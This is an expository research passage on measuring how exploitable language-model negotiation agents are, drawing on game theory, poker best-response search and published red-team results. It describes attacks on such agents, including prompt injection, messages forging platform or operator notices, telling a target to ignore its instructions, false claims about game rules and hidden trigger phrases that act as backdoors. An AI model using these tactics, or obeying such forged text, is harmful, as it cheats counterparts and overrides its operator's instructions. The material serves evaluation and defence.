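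*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) proves that some computable strategies have no computable best response in a large class of repeated games where later rounds count for less. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) identifies exactly the games where this happens when payoffs are long-run averages. The opponent's best reply must earn more against some of the target's moves than against others, so that the target can reward and punish. Matching pennies doesn't meet this condition because the best reply always earns 1. Nash's demand game with whole-number demands does, since the buyer's best reply earns 39 against a seller who demands 1, and 1 against a seller who demands 39. If a buyer and seller played that game forever, some computable sellers would have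 no computable best response.

None of this applies to a single capped negotiation, because the target in the proof needs infinitely many rounds to get through its list and unlimited memory to keep the history. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, credit Megiddo and Wigderson with observing in 1986 that a program can easily compute a best response when the number of rounds is finite. It can try every sequence of moves against the target and keep the best one. A program could do the same with $10^{5000}$ sequences of tokens if time did not matter.

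### Finite and still out of reach

An agent with limited memory has finitely many internal states, so game theorists model such players as *finite automata*. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that a best response to known automata can be found in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, found that the problem becomes hard when the responding player is unsure which automaton it faces, unless the number of candidates is fixed in advance. A seller with a hidden cost creates this uncertainty, since it is in effect a different automaton for each cost.

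Such results offer little help with language models, because the size of the problem includes the number of states, and a model that can read only the last 1,000 tokens of a conversation can already face $10^{5000}$ different texts. Restricting the search to simple opponents does not make the problem easier either. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) report in *Learn your opponent's strategy (in polynomial time)!* that Papadimitriou (1992), in *On Players with a Bounded Number of States*, showed that designing the best automaton gets harder as the limit on its states gets tighter. A small opponent cannot keep track of everything the target might do, so it has to economise on memory.

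A strategy that takes little computation to run can take a great deal of computation to exploit. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads its opponent's first moves as a proposed solution to a logic puzzle and cooperates afterwards only if the solution is right. The opponent has to solve the puzzle, while the agent only has to check the answer. They use this agent to prove that computing a best response to a fast-running strategy is NP-complete, meaning that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. A buyer would face the same difficulty with a seller who offers a discount to anyone who can solve a hard puzzle.

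Calculating an exact best response is practical if researchers write the fixed policy themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a simulated counterpart whose offers, acceptances and walk-aways follow known probabilities. Its messages hint at its mood and bargaining stance but never alter its price moves. The team worked backwards from the last round, as in the poker calculation, to find the policy that earns the most against this counterpart on average, and used that policy as a reference for 13 language models. Because the counterpart is the fixed party, the gap between a model and the reference measures how well the model exploits the counterpart, not how exploitable the model is.

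### Looking for a password

When the target is a language model, an evaluator usually has to estimate exploitability by holding conversations. It is easy to estimate what one opponent earns but hard to estimate the maximum over all opponents. For a single buyer whose gain always lies between 0 and 40, the standard deviation is at most 20, so the average over 400 conversations has a standard error of at most 1.

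Fortnow and Whang use a target that works like a combination lock to show how hard a best response can be to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the target defects until the opponent has played one particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates as long as the opponent defects. A lock with 41 states has a sequence of 40 moves, so someone who has read the program can open it in 40 rounds. But for any method of guessing, there is a sequence that the method will not hit in the first $2^{40}$ rounds, or about a trillion.

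A conversational seller could have the same flaw. Suppose it accepts 41 if a message contains a certain ten-token phrase and otherwise holds out for 79. There are $10^{50}$ possible phrases, and a buyer who knows the right one gains 39 instead of 1. No feasible number of conversations with randomly chosen phrases would distinguish this seller from one that always holds out. Someone with access to the training data could plant such a phrase, and nobody can rule out that training might produce one by accident.

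An evaluator can do better by assuming that the target is simple. Mor and colleagues proved that opponents can learn a target quickly if it is one of the simplest machines that support a given pair of payoffs. Each of these machines consists of a cycle of agreed moves and a chain of identical punishments. For a language model, the comparable assumption is that similar messages get similar replies. This may be roughly true of a particular model, but it does not follow from the definition of exploitability.

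### Why economic theory can ignore the wording

In one body of economic theory, nearly all of these messages are irrelevant. A message is *cheap talk* if, like a buyer's remark that money is tight, it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth.

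Suppose a seller knows the quality of a machine, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer decides how hard to run the machine based on its best estimate of the quality. The seller would like that estimate to be 10 points too high, but no more, because an overworked machine would come back broken. An exact report can't be credible, since the seller would always add something, but a vague one can be. If the seller says "low" for anything below 30 and "high" otherwise, the buyer estimates 15 or 65. A seller whose machine rates 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages and the boundary holds. With this much conflict, and with losses that grow as the square of the error, no equilibrium conveys more than two distinct messages.

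The choice of words doesn't matter as long as the listener understands them. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of a job applicant who could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low ability if the employer knew the code. They also note that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything, though they consider it absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. But if an applicant wants the better job whatever her ability, her claims convey nothing. Similarly, a seller who only cares about the price always wants the buyer to think its cost is high.

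Talk can still matter in bargaining if it affects whether negotiations continue. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds a round of talk before sealed bids of the kind that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. Each side can say whether it is keen to trade, and these two messages are again enough for talk to matter. Pretending not to be keen leads to a better price but may end the negotiations. A buyer with a lot to gain will not take that risk, so what each side says is partly credible.

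Under the *revelation principle*, which several economists established in the 1970s, any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure has the same outcomes as an honest equilibrium of a procedure in which each party privately reports its reservation price to a mediator. In the sealed-price game with $L = 100$, the seller would report 40 and the buyer 80, and the mediator would work out the ask of 51.67 and the bid of 61.67 and set the price at 56.67. If the buyer lied, the mediator would only compute a bid that the buyer could have made in the original game and had no reason to make. An economist can therefore study what is possible in bargaining without listing the sentences the parties might use, which is how Myerson and Satterthwaite proved their result about missed trades.

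If the same held for a fixed target, the best-response problem would be easy. With 41 possible prices and two possible signals, the buyer would have 82 moves per message and about 3.7 billion possible sequences of five messages, which a computer can enumerate.

But these results rely on equilibrium, where each party interprets the other's messages correctly, given how the other uses them. A fixed target just maps text to replies. It may accept 45 from a buyer who mentions a sick daughter and refuse 45 from a buyer who mentions an ill child. The theory would treat these messages as one because they carry the same information, but a best response has to use the one that works. The revelation principle doesn't remove the need to search either, because its mediator must already know which strategy to play for each party. Unless the designer built the target so that its prices don't depend on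 wording, the evaluator has no theoretical reason to leave any sentence out.

Human bargainers don't behave as the equilibrium models predict either. Farrell and Rabin cite experiments by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which people who could talk before bargaining achieved more of the gains from trade than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theoretical limit. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie. That honesty helps both sides on average, but a dishonest counterpart could exploit it.

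### Which messages count as bargaining

The evaluator still has to decide what the opponent may write. In terms of the earlier notation, let $M$ be the set of *admissible messages* and $\Sigma_M$ the opponent strategies that use nothing else. The most the opponent can gain, or approach, is

$$G_M(\pi) = \sup_{\sigma\in\Sigma_M} u_{\text{opponent}}(\pi,\sigma)$$

where sup is the least upper bound. Enlarging $M$ can raise this number but never lower it, so a target looks more exploitable as the rules for its opponents become looser.

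Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, used very loose rules. Opponents could send free-form messages along with formal actions such as offers, up to a fixed number of turns. The search for a strong opponent kept any behaviour that reliably increased the opponent's profit, including false commitments and *prompt injection*, which is text designed to make an agent follow instructions that did not come from its operator. They excluded only episodes in which a party's output did not correspond to a valid action. Even this exclusion can affect the result, because counting those episodes as failed talks worth zero would lower the opponent's average gain. Zhang and colleagues let the parties write freely, but offers had to stay within public price limits and could only move toward the other side.

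The case for allowing lies is strongest when they are about one's own budget. In the sealed-price game, a buyer who values the item at 80 bids 61.67 in equilibrium, and saying "I can't go above 62" is much the same move in words. Under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, a statement about what settlement a client would accept is not ordinarily a statement of material fact. An agent that believes every stated budget will do badly in ordinary commerce. But a company needs a figure that excludes such lies if it wants to know how its agent treats honest customers, or if it forbids its agents to lie and is testing one against another.

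False claims about facts or rules are harder to classify. A buyer might invent a rival offer of 45, or tell the seller that the platform cancels any listing that hasn't sold by the next message. Some false statements of fact may be fraud, so the seller might be able to undo the deal afterwards, which the score does not include. But few sellers would go to court over 15 dollars, and an evaluator who leaves these claims out will understate what those sellers lose. Claims about the rules also test something different from claims about a rival offer, because the target can usually check the rules in its own instructions but can't easily check another shop's price.

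A message can also imitate a notice from the platform or the target's operator, for example by announcing that the minimum price is now 1. If the seller obeys, a buyer who pays 1 gains 79, nearly twice the whole surplus from trade. For an agent that will negotiate with strangers over an open channel, leaving out these messages would exclude some of the most profitable attacks. The counterpart controls what it types, and the company loses the money whether the fault is called weak negotiation or a failure of software security. One can argue for the security label, since nobody would call a human salesperson a weak negotiator for obeying a convincing forged memo from head office. The remedy may also be different, such as software that keeps the operator's instructions apart from the counterpart's text.

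A single number can't serve all of these purposes. The hypothetical numbers below show the most a buyer could gain from two sellers as the rules loosen. Each row also allows everything in the rows above it.

| Messages the buyer may send | Buyer's greatest gain from seller A | Buyer's greatest gain from seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and true statements | 12 | 20 |
| Lies about the buyer's budget | 16 | 26 |
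| False claims about facts or rules | 20 | 28 |
| Text posing as a system notice | 39 | 28 |

Seller B is safer if we look only at the last row. A company whose software blocks fake notices before they reach the agent should prefer seller A, which gives up less in every other row. The separate figures also show what to fix. If seller A stopped obeying fake notices, the most a buyer could gain from it would fall from 39 to 20. Seller B already concedes half the surplus to a buyer who tells the truth.

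A search over a larger set of messages can give a worse estimate than a search over a smaller set, because there is more to look through. But any opponent that obeys the stricter rules also obeys the looser ones, so when the wider search finds nothing better, the evaluator should carry the narrower search's result down the table.

Stricter rules also have to be enforced. If an evaluator forbids lies about the budget, someone has to decide whether "sixty is really a stretch for me" is a lie from a buyer with 80 to spend. If a language model decides, an opponent optimised for profit will tend to find the phrasings that it wrongly allows, and the figure for honest buyers will then include some dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem because their method needs only the profit from each episode, not labelled transcripts.

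## How is a best response approximated, and what does a failed search prove?

After deciding which messages the opponent may send, an evaluator still has to find an opponent that uses them well. Poker researchers faced the same task in no-limit hold'em, where an exact best response is too hard to compute. They wrote programs that search for a good response and tested them on simple targets whose exact exploitability they already knew. Some searches found nearly all the possible winnings, and others missed a third or more.

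### Looking one move ahead

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, a program that plays ordinary hands against the target and chooses each move with a short calculation. The program needs the probability that the target would make each possible move with each hand it might hold.

At the start of a hand, the program treats every pair of cards the target could hold as equally likely. Whenever the target moves, the program multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the target would make that move with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the Kuhn poker example, the target bets every king and half its jacks, so for an opponent who holds the queen and sees a bet, the probability that the target has a king is two-thirds.

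The program then scores its options as if betting stopped after the target's next reply. Folding scores zero. If the pot holds $P$, calling costs $c$ and the program would win with probability $w$, then

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

In the Kuhn example the pot holds 3 after the bet, calling costs 1 and the queen wins one time in three. Calling scores 1/3, so the program calls, as the exact best response does. For a raise of $b$,

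$$U(\text{raise}) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\big]$$

where $f$ is the chance that the target folds and $w'$ is the chance of beating the hands that it does not fold. Suppose the pot holds 10, there is nothing to call, and the program would win half the time if nobody bet. Checking scores 5. If a bet of 10 makes the target fold half its hands, and the program beats 40% of the rest, betting scores $5 + 0.5\times(8-6) = 6$.

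The program assumes that betting stops, a hand-made rule that is usually wrong, so it misses many of the best moves. But it plays legal poker, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response.

Lisý and Bowling ran local best response against strong programs from the annual computer poker competition. The top three in 2016 finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other. The table gives local best response's winnings, in the same unit, against Slumbot, which came second, Act1, which came third, and another program that distinguishes every combination of cards but has a strategy for only four moves: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything.

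| What local best response may do | Slumbot | Act1 | Program with four planned moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, in all rounds | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| The four planned moves, in the last two rounds only | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, in all rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds only | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Against the strongest versions of this opponent, Slumbot and Act1 would have lost far less by folding every hand, which costs 750.

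The results depend heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set up the search. Local best response won about five times as much from Slumbot when it had to wait until the third round before betting. When it can bet earlier, it bets before it has learned much about the target's hand, or it scares the target into folding a small pot. The same happens against a no-limit player who always calls, from whom a best response wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the first round and 49 when it had to wait for the third. An evaluator who tried only the version with every bet size in every round would have reported that Slumbot loses 763 milli-big-blinds a hand, barely worse than folding every hand.

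The clearest failed search was against the program with four planned moves. The program's exact exploitability is 90 against an opponent who keeps to those moves, yet local best response lost 536 to the program. An opponent can always break even by copying the target and taking each seat half the time, so a negative result proves that the search failed. In bargaining, the equivalent floor is the outside option, since any opponent can walk away with zero. When Lisý and Bowling allowed 56 bet sizes, the program lost 2,403 a hand because it treated each unfamiliar bet as one of its planned sizes, and a handful of unplanned sizes was enough to win 1,849.

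### Training an opponent

Local best response relies on a rule that suits poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network that learns how much each position is worth. Because the target's policy is fixed, their method can treat the target as part of the environment and look for a best response with ordinary *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries moves and shifts toward those that earn more.

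At each decision point, the program works out the probability of each hand the target might hold, as local best response does, and draws one at random. It then simulates a possible continuation, using the target's own policy for the target's moves and favoring moves of its own that look valuable or that it has seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, it stops and the network estimates that position's value. After many simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often it explored each one. The result of the finished game then trains the network. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's specialized chips to play the games and four more to train the network.

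The program can also work with a target that reveals its moves but not their probabilities. It can query the target repeatedly, or it can train a model to imitate the target and search against that model. A poor imitation weakens the search, but the final games are against the real target, so the winnings are still a lower bound on what a best response would win.

### Checks against a known answer

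Timbers and colleagues tested the method on targets whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. In Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting, the learned search recovered 98% of the exact exploitability of a player who moves at random. In seven other small games, it recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% against more sophisticated targets, produced by ten steps of an equilibrium-finding algorithm.

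The team also used two very weak players in heads-up limit hold'em, where the 2011 method computes exploitability exactly. The exact figures below are sums over both seats, so the figure for the player that always calls is twice the 1,163 that Johanson and colleagues reported.

| Target | Exact answer | Local best response found | Learned search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2,330 | 99% | 97% |
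| Plays at random | 8,800 | 65% | 90% |

Local best response uses a hand-made rule that assumes nobody raises again. It does well against the player who always calls because that player never raises, but it misses a third of what it could win against random play, which sometimes does. The learned search doesn't use such a rule, and it recovered at least 90% of the exact answer against both players.

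As in limit hold'em, results from direct play cannot replace a search. Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 competition, yet local best response won up to 4,020 from Slumbot and only up to 3,302 from Act1.

A ranking of agents by exploitability can reverse when the search for a best response improves, because each measured value is only a lower bound. In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two agents with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, changing only how the network learned to value positions. One agent won just 23% of its games against the other. An opponent trained to exploit each agent beat the weaker one in about 20% of games and the stronger one in about 40%, which suggests that the weaker agent is harder to exploit. But when the researchers trained the opponent first against an AlphaZero agent that looked ahead very little, then raised the amount of lookahead in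 stages, the opponent's win rate rose to around 90%. The earlier figures therefore depended as much on the training schedule as on the agents.

A more general search is not always stronger either. Using the four basic moves, the learned opponent won 1,259 from a reconstruction of Slumbot. That beat every result for local best response when local best response could bet in all rounds. But local best response, a rule that takes little compute, won 4,020 after its designers told it to wait before betting.

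### When the search finds little

Write $\hat\sigma$ for the strongest opponent that a search found. Then

$$u_{\text{opponent}}(\pi,\hat\sigma) \le G_M(\pi)$$

because $\hat\sigma$ is one of the strategies over which $G_M$ takes the maximum. If the best buyer found gains 30 from a seller, someone can gain at least 30. If the best buyer found gains 2, someone can gain at least 2, which is compatible with a true figure of 2 or 39. A large result is therefore informative whoever did the search, while a small one is only as good as the search behind it.

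Failed searches have misled researchers who test image classifiers. Many teams have proposed defenses against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, designed to make a model give a wrong answer. These teams reported that known attacks failed, but other researchers soon broke the defenses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain why random testing is weak: if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. They argue that an evaluator has to design attacks for the particular defense, assume the attacker knows how it works, and try several different kinds of attack with carefully tuned settings.

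Some defenses hide the signal an attack follows but leave the weakness in place. Many attacks on image classifiers use the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to the input would change the output. Some defenses distort the gradient, so the attack can miss harmful inputs that are just as common as before. A negotiating agent could hide a weakness in a similar way without anyone intending it. Suppose a seller answers every offer above its secret threshold with "accepted" and every other offer with the same polite refusal. A buyer who varies the wording of low offers sees no sign of progress, and may stop searching just short of a message that would have lowered the threshold.

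Timbers and colleagues point out that a learned opponent also shows how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, they compared a player who always folds, whose exploitability is 1, with a strategy from an equilibrium-finding algorithm stopped after seven steps, whose exploitability is 1.01. Although the two are about equally exploitable, the learned opponent reached its full winnings much sooner against the player who always folds. For a company whose customers each hold one or two conversations with its sales agent, a weakness that takes thousands of attempts to find is less urgent than one the first haggler will find, at least until someone publishes how to exploit it. But the effort also depends on the searcher, and a better one may find the same weakness much faster.

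### From hands of cards to conversations

A search against a conversational target can use the same structure. *Value Probes* (2026), on automated testing of language models for harmful behavior, treats a test as a search through a tree of conversations. Each position is the conversation so far, and each move is the tester's next message. The target's reply, which varies between attempts, leads to the next position. The tester must choose how to explore the tree and how to estimate how promising an unfinished conversation is. It could explore by following one branch and backing up when that branch looks unpromising, or by pursuing several promising branches at once. The two choices are independent, and poker searches involve both. To estimate values, local best response uses a fixed rule, and the learned search uses a trained network.

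In bargaining, the final score is the opponent's surplus, but it is hard to estimate halfway through. A seller who has just come down from 75 to 68 may be about to concede more or may have reached its limit. A language model can guess, and the search then prunes branches based on its guesses.

Rewinding the conversation during a search can also overstate what a buyer would earn. Suppose the seller accepts an offer of 45 one time in ten and otherwise ends the talks. A tester that can rewind and try the same offer ten times has a 65% chance of recording a deal worth 35 to the buyer, but a real buyer gets one attempt, worth 3.5 on average. A branch found by rewinding only suggests a strategy, so the evaluator has to play that strategy from the start, without rewinding, to learn what it earns.

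In poker, the opponent knows the target's strategy but not its cards. Likewise, a bargaining opponent may know the seller's instructions but not its reservation price. If that price never changes, though, repeated testing can fit the opponent to it. Wang and colleagues used a cost of 40 and a value of 80 in every episode of their trading game. The opponent never saw the seller's cost, but a search that keeps whichever prompt earns the most can settle on offers that suit a cost of 40. If the cost varied between episodes, as cards do between hands, the opponent would have to learn it from the conversation.

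The strength of the model behind the opponent also matters. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model, with 30 billion parameters, trained only on the economic results of its deals. The paper reports that, in negotiations held out from training, this model extracted more than twice as much surplus as far larger general models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. An evaluator who only prompts a large model to bargain hard may therefore be running a weak search.

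Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained opponents against frozen language models. In each round of their game, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each sends one free message, then both simultaneously state how many coins they want. If the requests exceed ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the requests. The players see each other's hands and requests before the next round. Each player averages 50 a round if both tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins, compared with 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

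The target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The opponent was a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters, trained only on its own reward. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the target's expense, and the gap kept widening. In some conversations it told the target that scissors beat rock and that the target should therefore ask for less, and the target went along with it.

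The same training method failed to exploit agents that Piche and colleagues had trained to reciprocate. They used Advantage Alignment, which pushes an agent to help its partner when the agent has been doing well and to hurt its partner when the agent has been doing badly. Averaged over eight runs, the opponents trained against these agents ended up cooperating. A separate set of greedy agents earned slightly more than the reciprocating agents in direct play, 30.0 a round against 26.2. But two reciprocating agents earned 41.6 each when playing each other, so greed was less profitable against them than cooperation.

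This failed search is some evidence of robustness, because the same method had found a serious weakness in another model in the same game. A larger opponent, a longer run or a different training method might still succeed. Piche and colleagues say that they tested robustness empirically and offer no worst-case guarantee, which they call "not straightforward to define in general-sum games".

### The best of sixty

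Wang and colleagues searched over prompts for a language model playing the opponent. In each of five rounds, they generated three variants of each surviving prompt, played them against the target and kept the four that earned the most, for a total of at most 60 candidates.

The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate that candidate's true gain. Suppose all 60 candidates have a true average gain of 20, and each measurement has a standard error of 3. The highest of 60 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.3 standard errors above the mean, so the top candidate will score about 27. None of these prompts truly gains 27 on average against this target, so that score is not a valid lower bound on exploitability.

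Choosing the winner first and then measuring it again in new conversations corrects this error, because its expected score is then its true value, 20. Wang and colleagues did this with 20 new episodes for each finished opponent. Measuring the top five again and reporting the highest score would bring back part of the error, about 3.5 points in this example. If 20 conversations give a standard error of 3, reducing it to 0.7 takes 400.

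Fresh conversations correct the reported number but cannot recover a better candidate that the search discarded. With this much noise, a prompt truly worth 22 would outscore any particular rival worth 20 only about two-thirds of the time, and it has to outscore 59 rivals to be selected. An evaluator with a fixed number of conversations has to divide them between trying more candidates and measuring each one more carefully.

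### Budgets and rival methods

A single extraction figure does not show whether a longer search would have extracted more. An evaluator can show this by plotting what the best opponent found so far earns in fresh conversations against the number of conversations the search has used. Suppose a buyer search reaches 12 after 100 conversations, 19 after 1,000 and 26 after 10,000. The figure of 26 is clearly too low an estimate of what a best response would earn, because earnings were still rising when the search stopped. If the search had instead reached 12, 19 and 19.5, continuing it would probably add little.

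A flat curve can also mislead. The opponent that Piche and colleagues trained against GPT-OSS-120B did poorly for dozens of steps, so an evaluator who stopped at step 40 would have called the target robust. The seller with a secret ten-token phrase would produce a perfectly flat curve for any feasible amount of search. Training runs also differ by chance, so the curve should be based on several runs.

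When a search levels off, it has usually found all that its method can find, and a different method may find more. Slumbot lost 763, 1,259 and 4,020 to three searches, and only the largest loss belongs in a summary of its exploitability. For a negotiator, an evaluator might combine a search over prompts, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and a few scripts written by experienced human bargainers, then measure the strongest again on fresh conversations.

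Variety within one method helps for the same reason. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) looks for equilibria in games with continuous choices, such as amounts of money, by training a group of candidate best responses and using whichever currently does best. In some games, one candidate beat the others from the start and the others never improved, so the group was no better than a single candidate. Martin and Sandholm addressed this by training all the candidates, giving more weight to the higher-ranked ones. A search that keeps only its top-scoring negotiators can narrow in a similar way, until they all use the same tactic, such as a fake deadline, in different words.

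### Planting a weakness

The evaluator can also check the search itself. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for attacks on image classifiers. They replaced the last layer of a defended classifier, training a new one for each test image to separate slightly altered copies of the image from copies altered as much as the rules allow. The new classifier labels the more heavily altered copies differently from the original, so an adversarial example certainly exists. They then ran the attack from the original evaluation on this classifier. If the attack found nothing, it was too weak to support any claim about the real defense.

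The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. They also ran a purely random attack on each modified classifier, because if random guessing can find a planted flaw, finding it doesn't show that an attack is strong.

The same test would work for a negotiator. Suppose a seller appears to accept nothing below 60, so the best buyer found gains 20. The evaluator makes a copy that behaves identically except that it accepts 45 from any buyer who has refused two offers and then mentioned a rival shop, and repeats the search on the copy. A good search should now find a gain close to 35. If it still finds only about 20, its failure to get past 20 with the original seller is little evidence that no buyer can. Testing buyers that send random haggling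 messages would show how easily the flaw is found by chance.

Some agents have a filter that blocks suspicious messages, and a search may ignore it. For classifiers with a similar detector, Zimmermann and colleagues added a reversed test, in which the attack has to find altered images that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both the original and reversed tests must be responding to the detector. A negotiation search could be given the same pair of tasks, one to evade the filter and one to trigger it.

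Planted weaknesses only cover the kinds that the evaluator thought of. If they range from weaknesses that a single persuasive claim can exploit to ones that require a sequence of moves over several turns, the evaluator can see where the search stops working. At the extreme, a weakness triggered only by a secret phrase would defeat any search. A scripted target avoids some of the guesswork. Zhang and colleagues could calculate the best policy against their simulated counterpart exactly, so an evaluator could run a search against it and measure what share of the exact value the search recovers, as Timbers and colleagues did with poker.

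### Searching again after a repair

After a developer fixes a weakness, testing the repaired agent against the opponent that exposed it shows only how much that opponent can still gain. Suppose a seller loses 39 to a buyer who forges notices from the platform, and the developer tells the seller to ignore such notices. The old buyer may now gain 15, while a new one that forges a quotation from a rival shop gains 28. The relevant figure is 28, and only a new search can find it. Carlini and colleagues likewise call for new attacks on each new defense for image classifiers, because existing attacks have been tuned only to existing defenses.

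Wang and colleagues repaired their targets by having each one summarize its worst losses as a short list of rules and adding those rules to its instructions. Their main results for the repaired agents come from tests against the original opponents. In preliminary tests against opponents optimized again after the repair, most of the repaired agents still did well, but a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. A search after a repair should have at least the budget of the original search. It should also include some candidates written from scratch, since variants of an opponent that no longer works may all fail for the same reason.

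## What do searched and trained opponents extract from language-model negotiators?

Wang and colleagues set up six language models as sellers and tuned a buyer's prompt against each. Five of the six sold below their own cost on average. With an ordinary prompt, the same buyer had gained only 18 to 29 of the 40 available. Other teams have trained opponents by reinforcement learning, and these also take far more than general-purpose models do, although the rules of their games prevent the worst losses.

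### One opponent model, six targets

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 acted as every opponent. Its starting prompt described the rules, gave it its private number and told it to maximize its own payoff. The search tried up to 60 variants of that prompt and ranked them by the opponent's profit. Wang and colleagues then ran the ordinary opponent and the optimized one against the unchanged target for 20 new episodes each.

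In the trade game, renting out a graphics processor for a day costs the target 40, the opponent values the rental at 80, and the two have at most ten turns in total. In a second game, called ultimatum bargaining although both sides can make proposals, the parties divide 100. Each subtracts a reservation value of 30 from its share, so any agreement again produces a total surplus of 40. If they don't agree, both get zero.

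The table gives the opponent's average gain in both games. The last column is the average price the optimized buyer paid, which is 80 minus its gain.

| Target | Dividing 100: ordinary opponent | Dividing 100: optimized opponent | Trade: ordinary opponent | Trade: optimized opponent | Average price in the trade game after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 29.10 | 60.26 | 19.74 |
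| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 25.65 | 48.75 | 31.25 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 24.55 | 48.50 | 31.50 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 24.80 | 45.25 | 34.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 19.68 | 40.50 | 39.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 17.85 | 36.75 | 43.25 |

The two sides' gains add up to 40 whenever there is a deal, so an opponent that gains more than 40 has left the target worse off than if it had refused. GPT-OSS-120B did worst as a target. In all 20 of its test episodes in the dividing game, the opponent got 95 and GPT-OSS-120B got 5, which is 25 less than it would have got by walking away.

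### What the averages hide

Wang and colleagues label the 95% interval beside each increase as the interval for that increase, but it is centred on the optimized opponent's average and leaves out the uncertainty in the ordinary opponent's result. For GPT-OSS-120B in the dividing game, for example, the increase is 44.5 but the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0. The increases in these two games are still statistically significant, with p-values of at most 0.0057.

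Although the intervals are mislabeled, they are narrow enough in the trade game to imply that all 20 negotiations with each target ended in a deal. A single failure would have made any of these intervals more than 50% wider. The average prices in the last column above therefore follow directly from the gains.

The paper's table of target earnings shows that GPT-5.2 lost 13.10 on average in the dividing game, although the opponent's average gain of 39.10, just under 40, makes it look like the sturdiest target. For the other five targets, the two sides' averages add up to exactly 40, so every episode ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which is 65% of 40, so it agreed in 13 of the 20 episodes and refused in 7. In the 13 deals, the opponent gained about 60 and GPT-5.2 lost about 20, accepting roughly 10 of the 100. The paper's interval fits this reading, because 13 gains of 60 and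 7 zeros would give a margin of about 13.8 on either side of the average, which matches the paper's.

Kimi-K2 agreed every time and lost only 2.40 on average. GPT-5.2 is therefore less exploitable than Kimi-K2 when measured by the opponent's gain, but more exploitable when measured by the target's own loss. The search maximized the opponent's profit, so it doesn't estimate how much either model could have lost to an opponent trying to harm it.

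One of two further games the team ran was a sealed-bid auction in which both bidders value the item at 30 and can talk before bidding. The ordinary opponent gained between 4.45 and 14.49, and the optimized one between 16.80 and 29.15. The optimized opponent won almost every auction against GPT-OSS-120B with a bid near zero. These results are harder to classify, because a target that bids low and loses is no worse off than one that stayed out.

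In the other game, two parties each privately commit money to a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. If the commitments fall short, both get their money back. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the optimized opponent contributed nothing and gained 70 in every episode, while GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole 100 and so lost 30. Against the other five targets, the optimized opponent gained between 30 and 45.5, compared with 16 to 21 for the ordinary opponent.

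### Forged notices and ordinary haggling

Wang and colleagues grouped snippets of the optimized opponents' messages by wording and had a language model name each group. Some opponents posed as the platform, an auditor or the people running the test, and a few told the target to ignore its instructions. Others made false claims about how the game displayed or calculated payoffs, or offered a short menu in which every option favored the opponent. Many haggled hard by opening with an extreme price, mentioning a cheaper rival or a deadline, or asking the seller for the lowest price it would take. In one group, the opponents simply proposed an even split.

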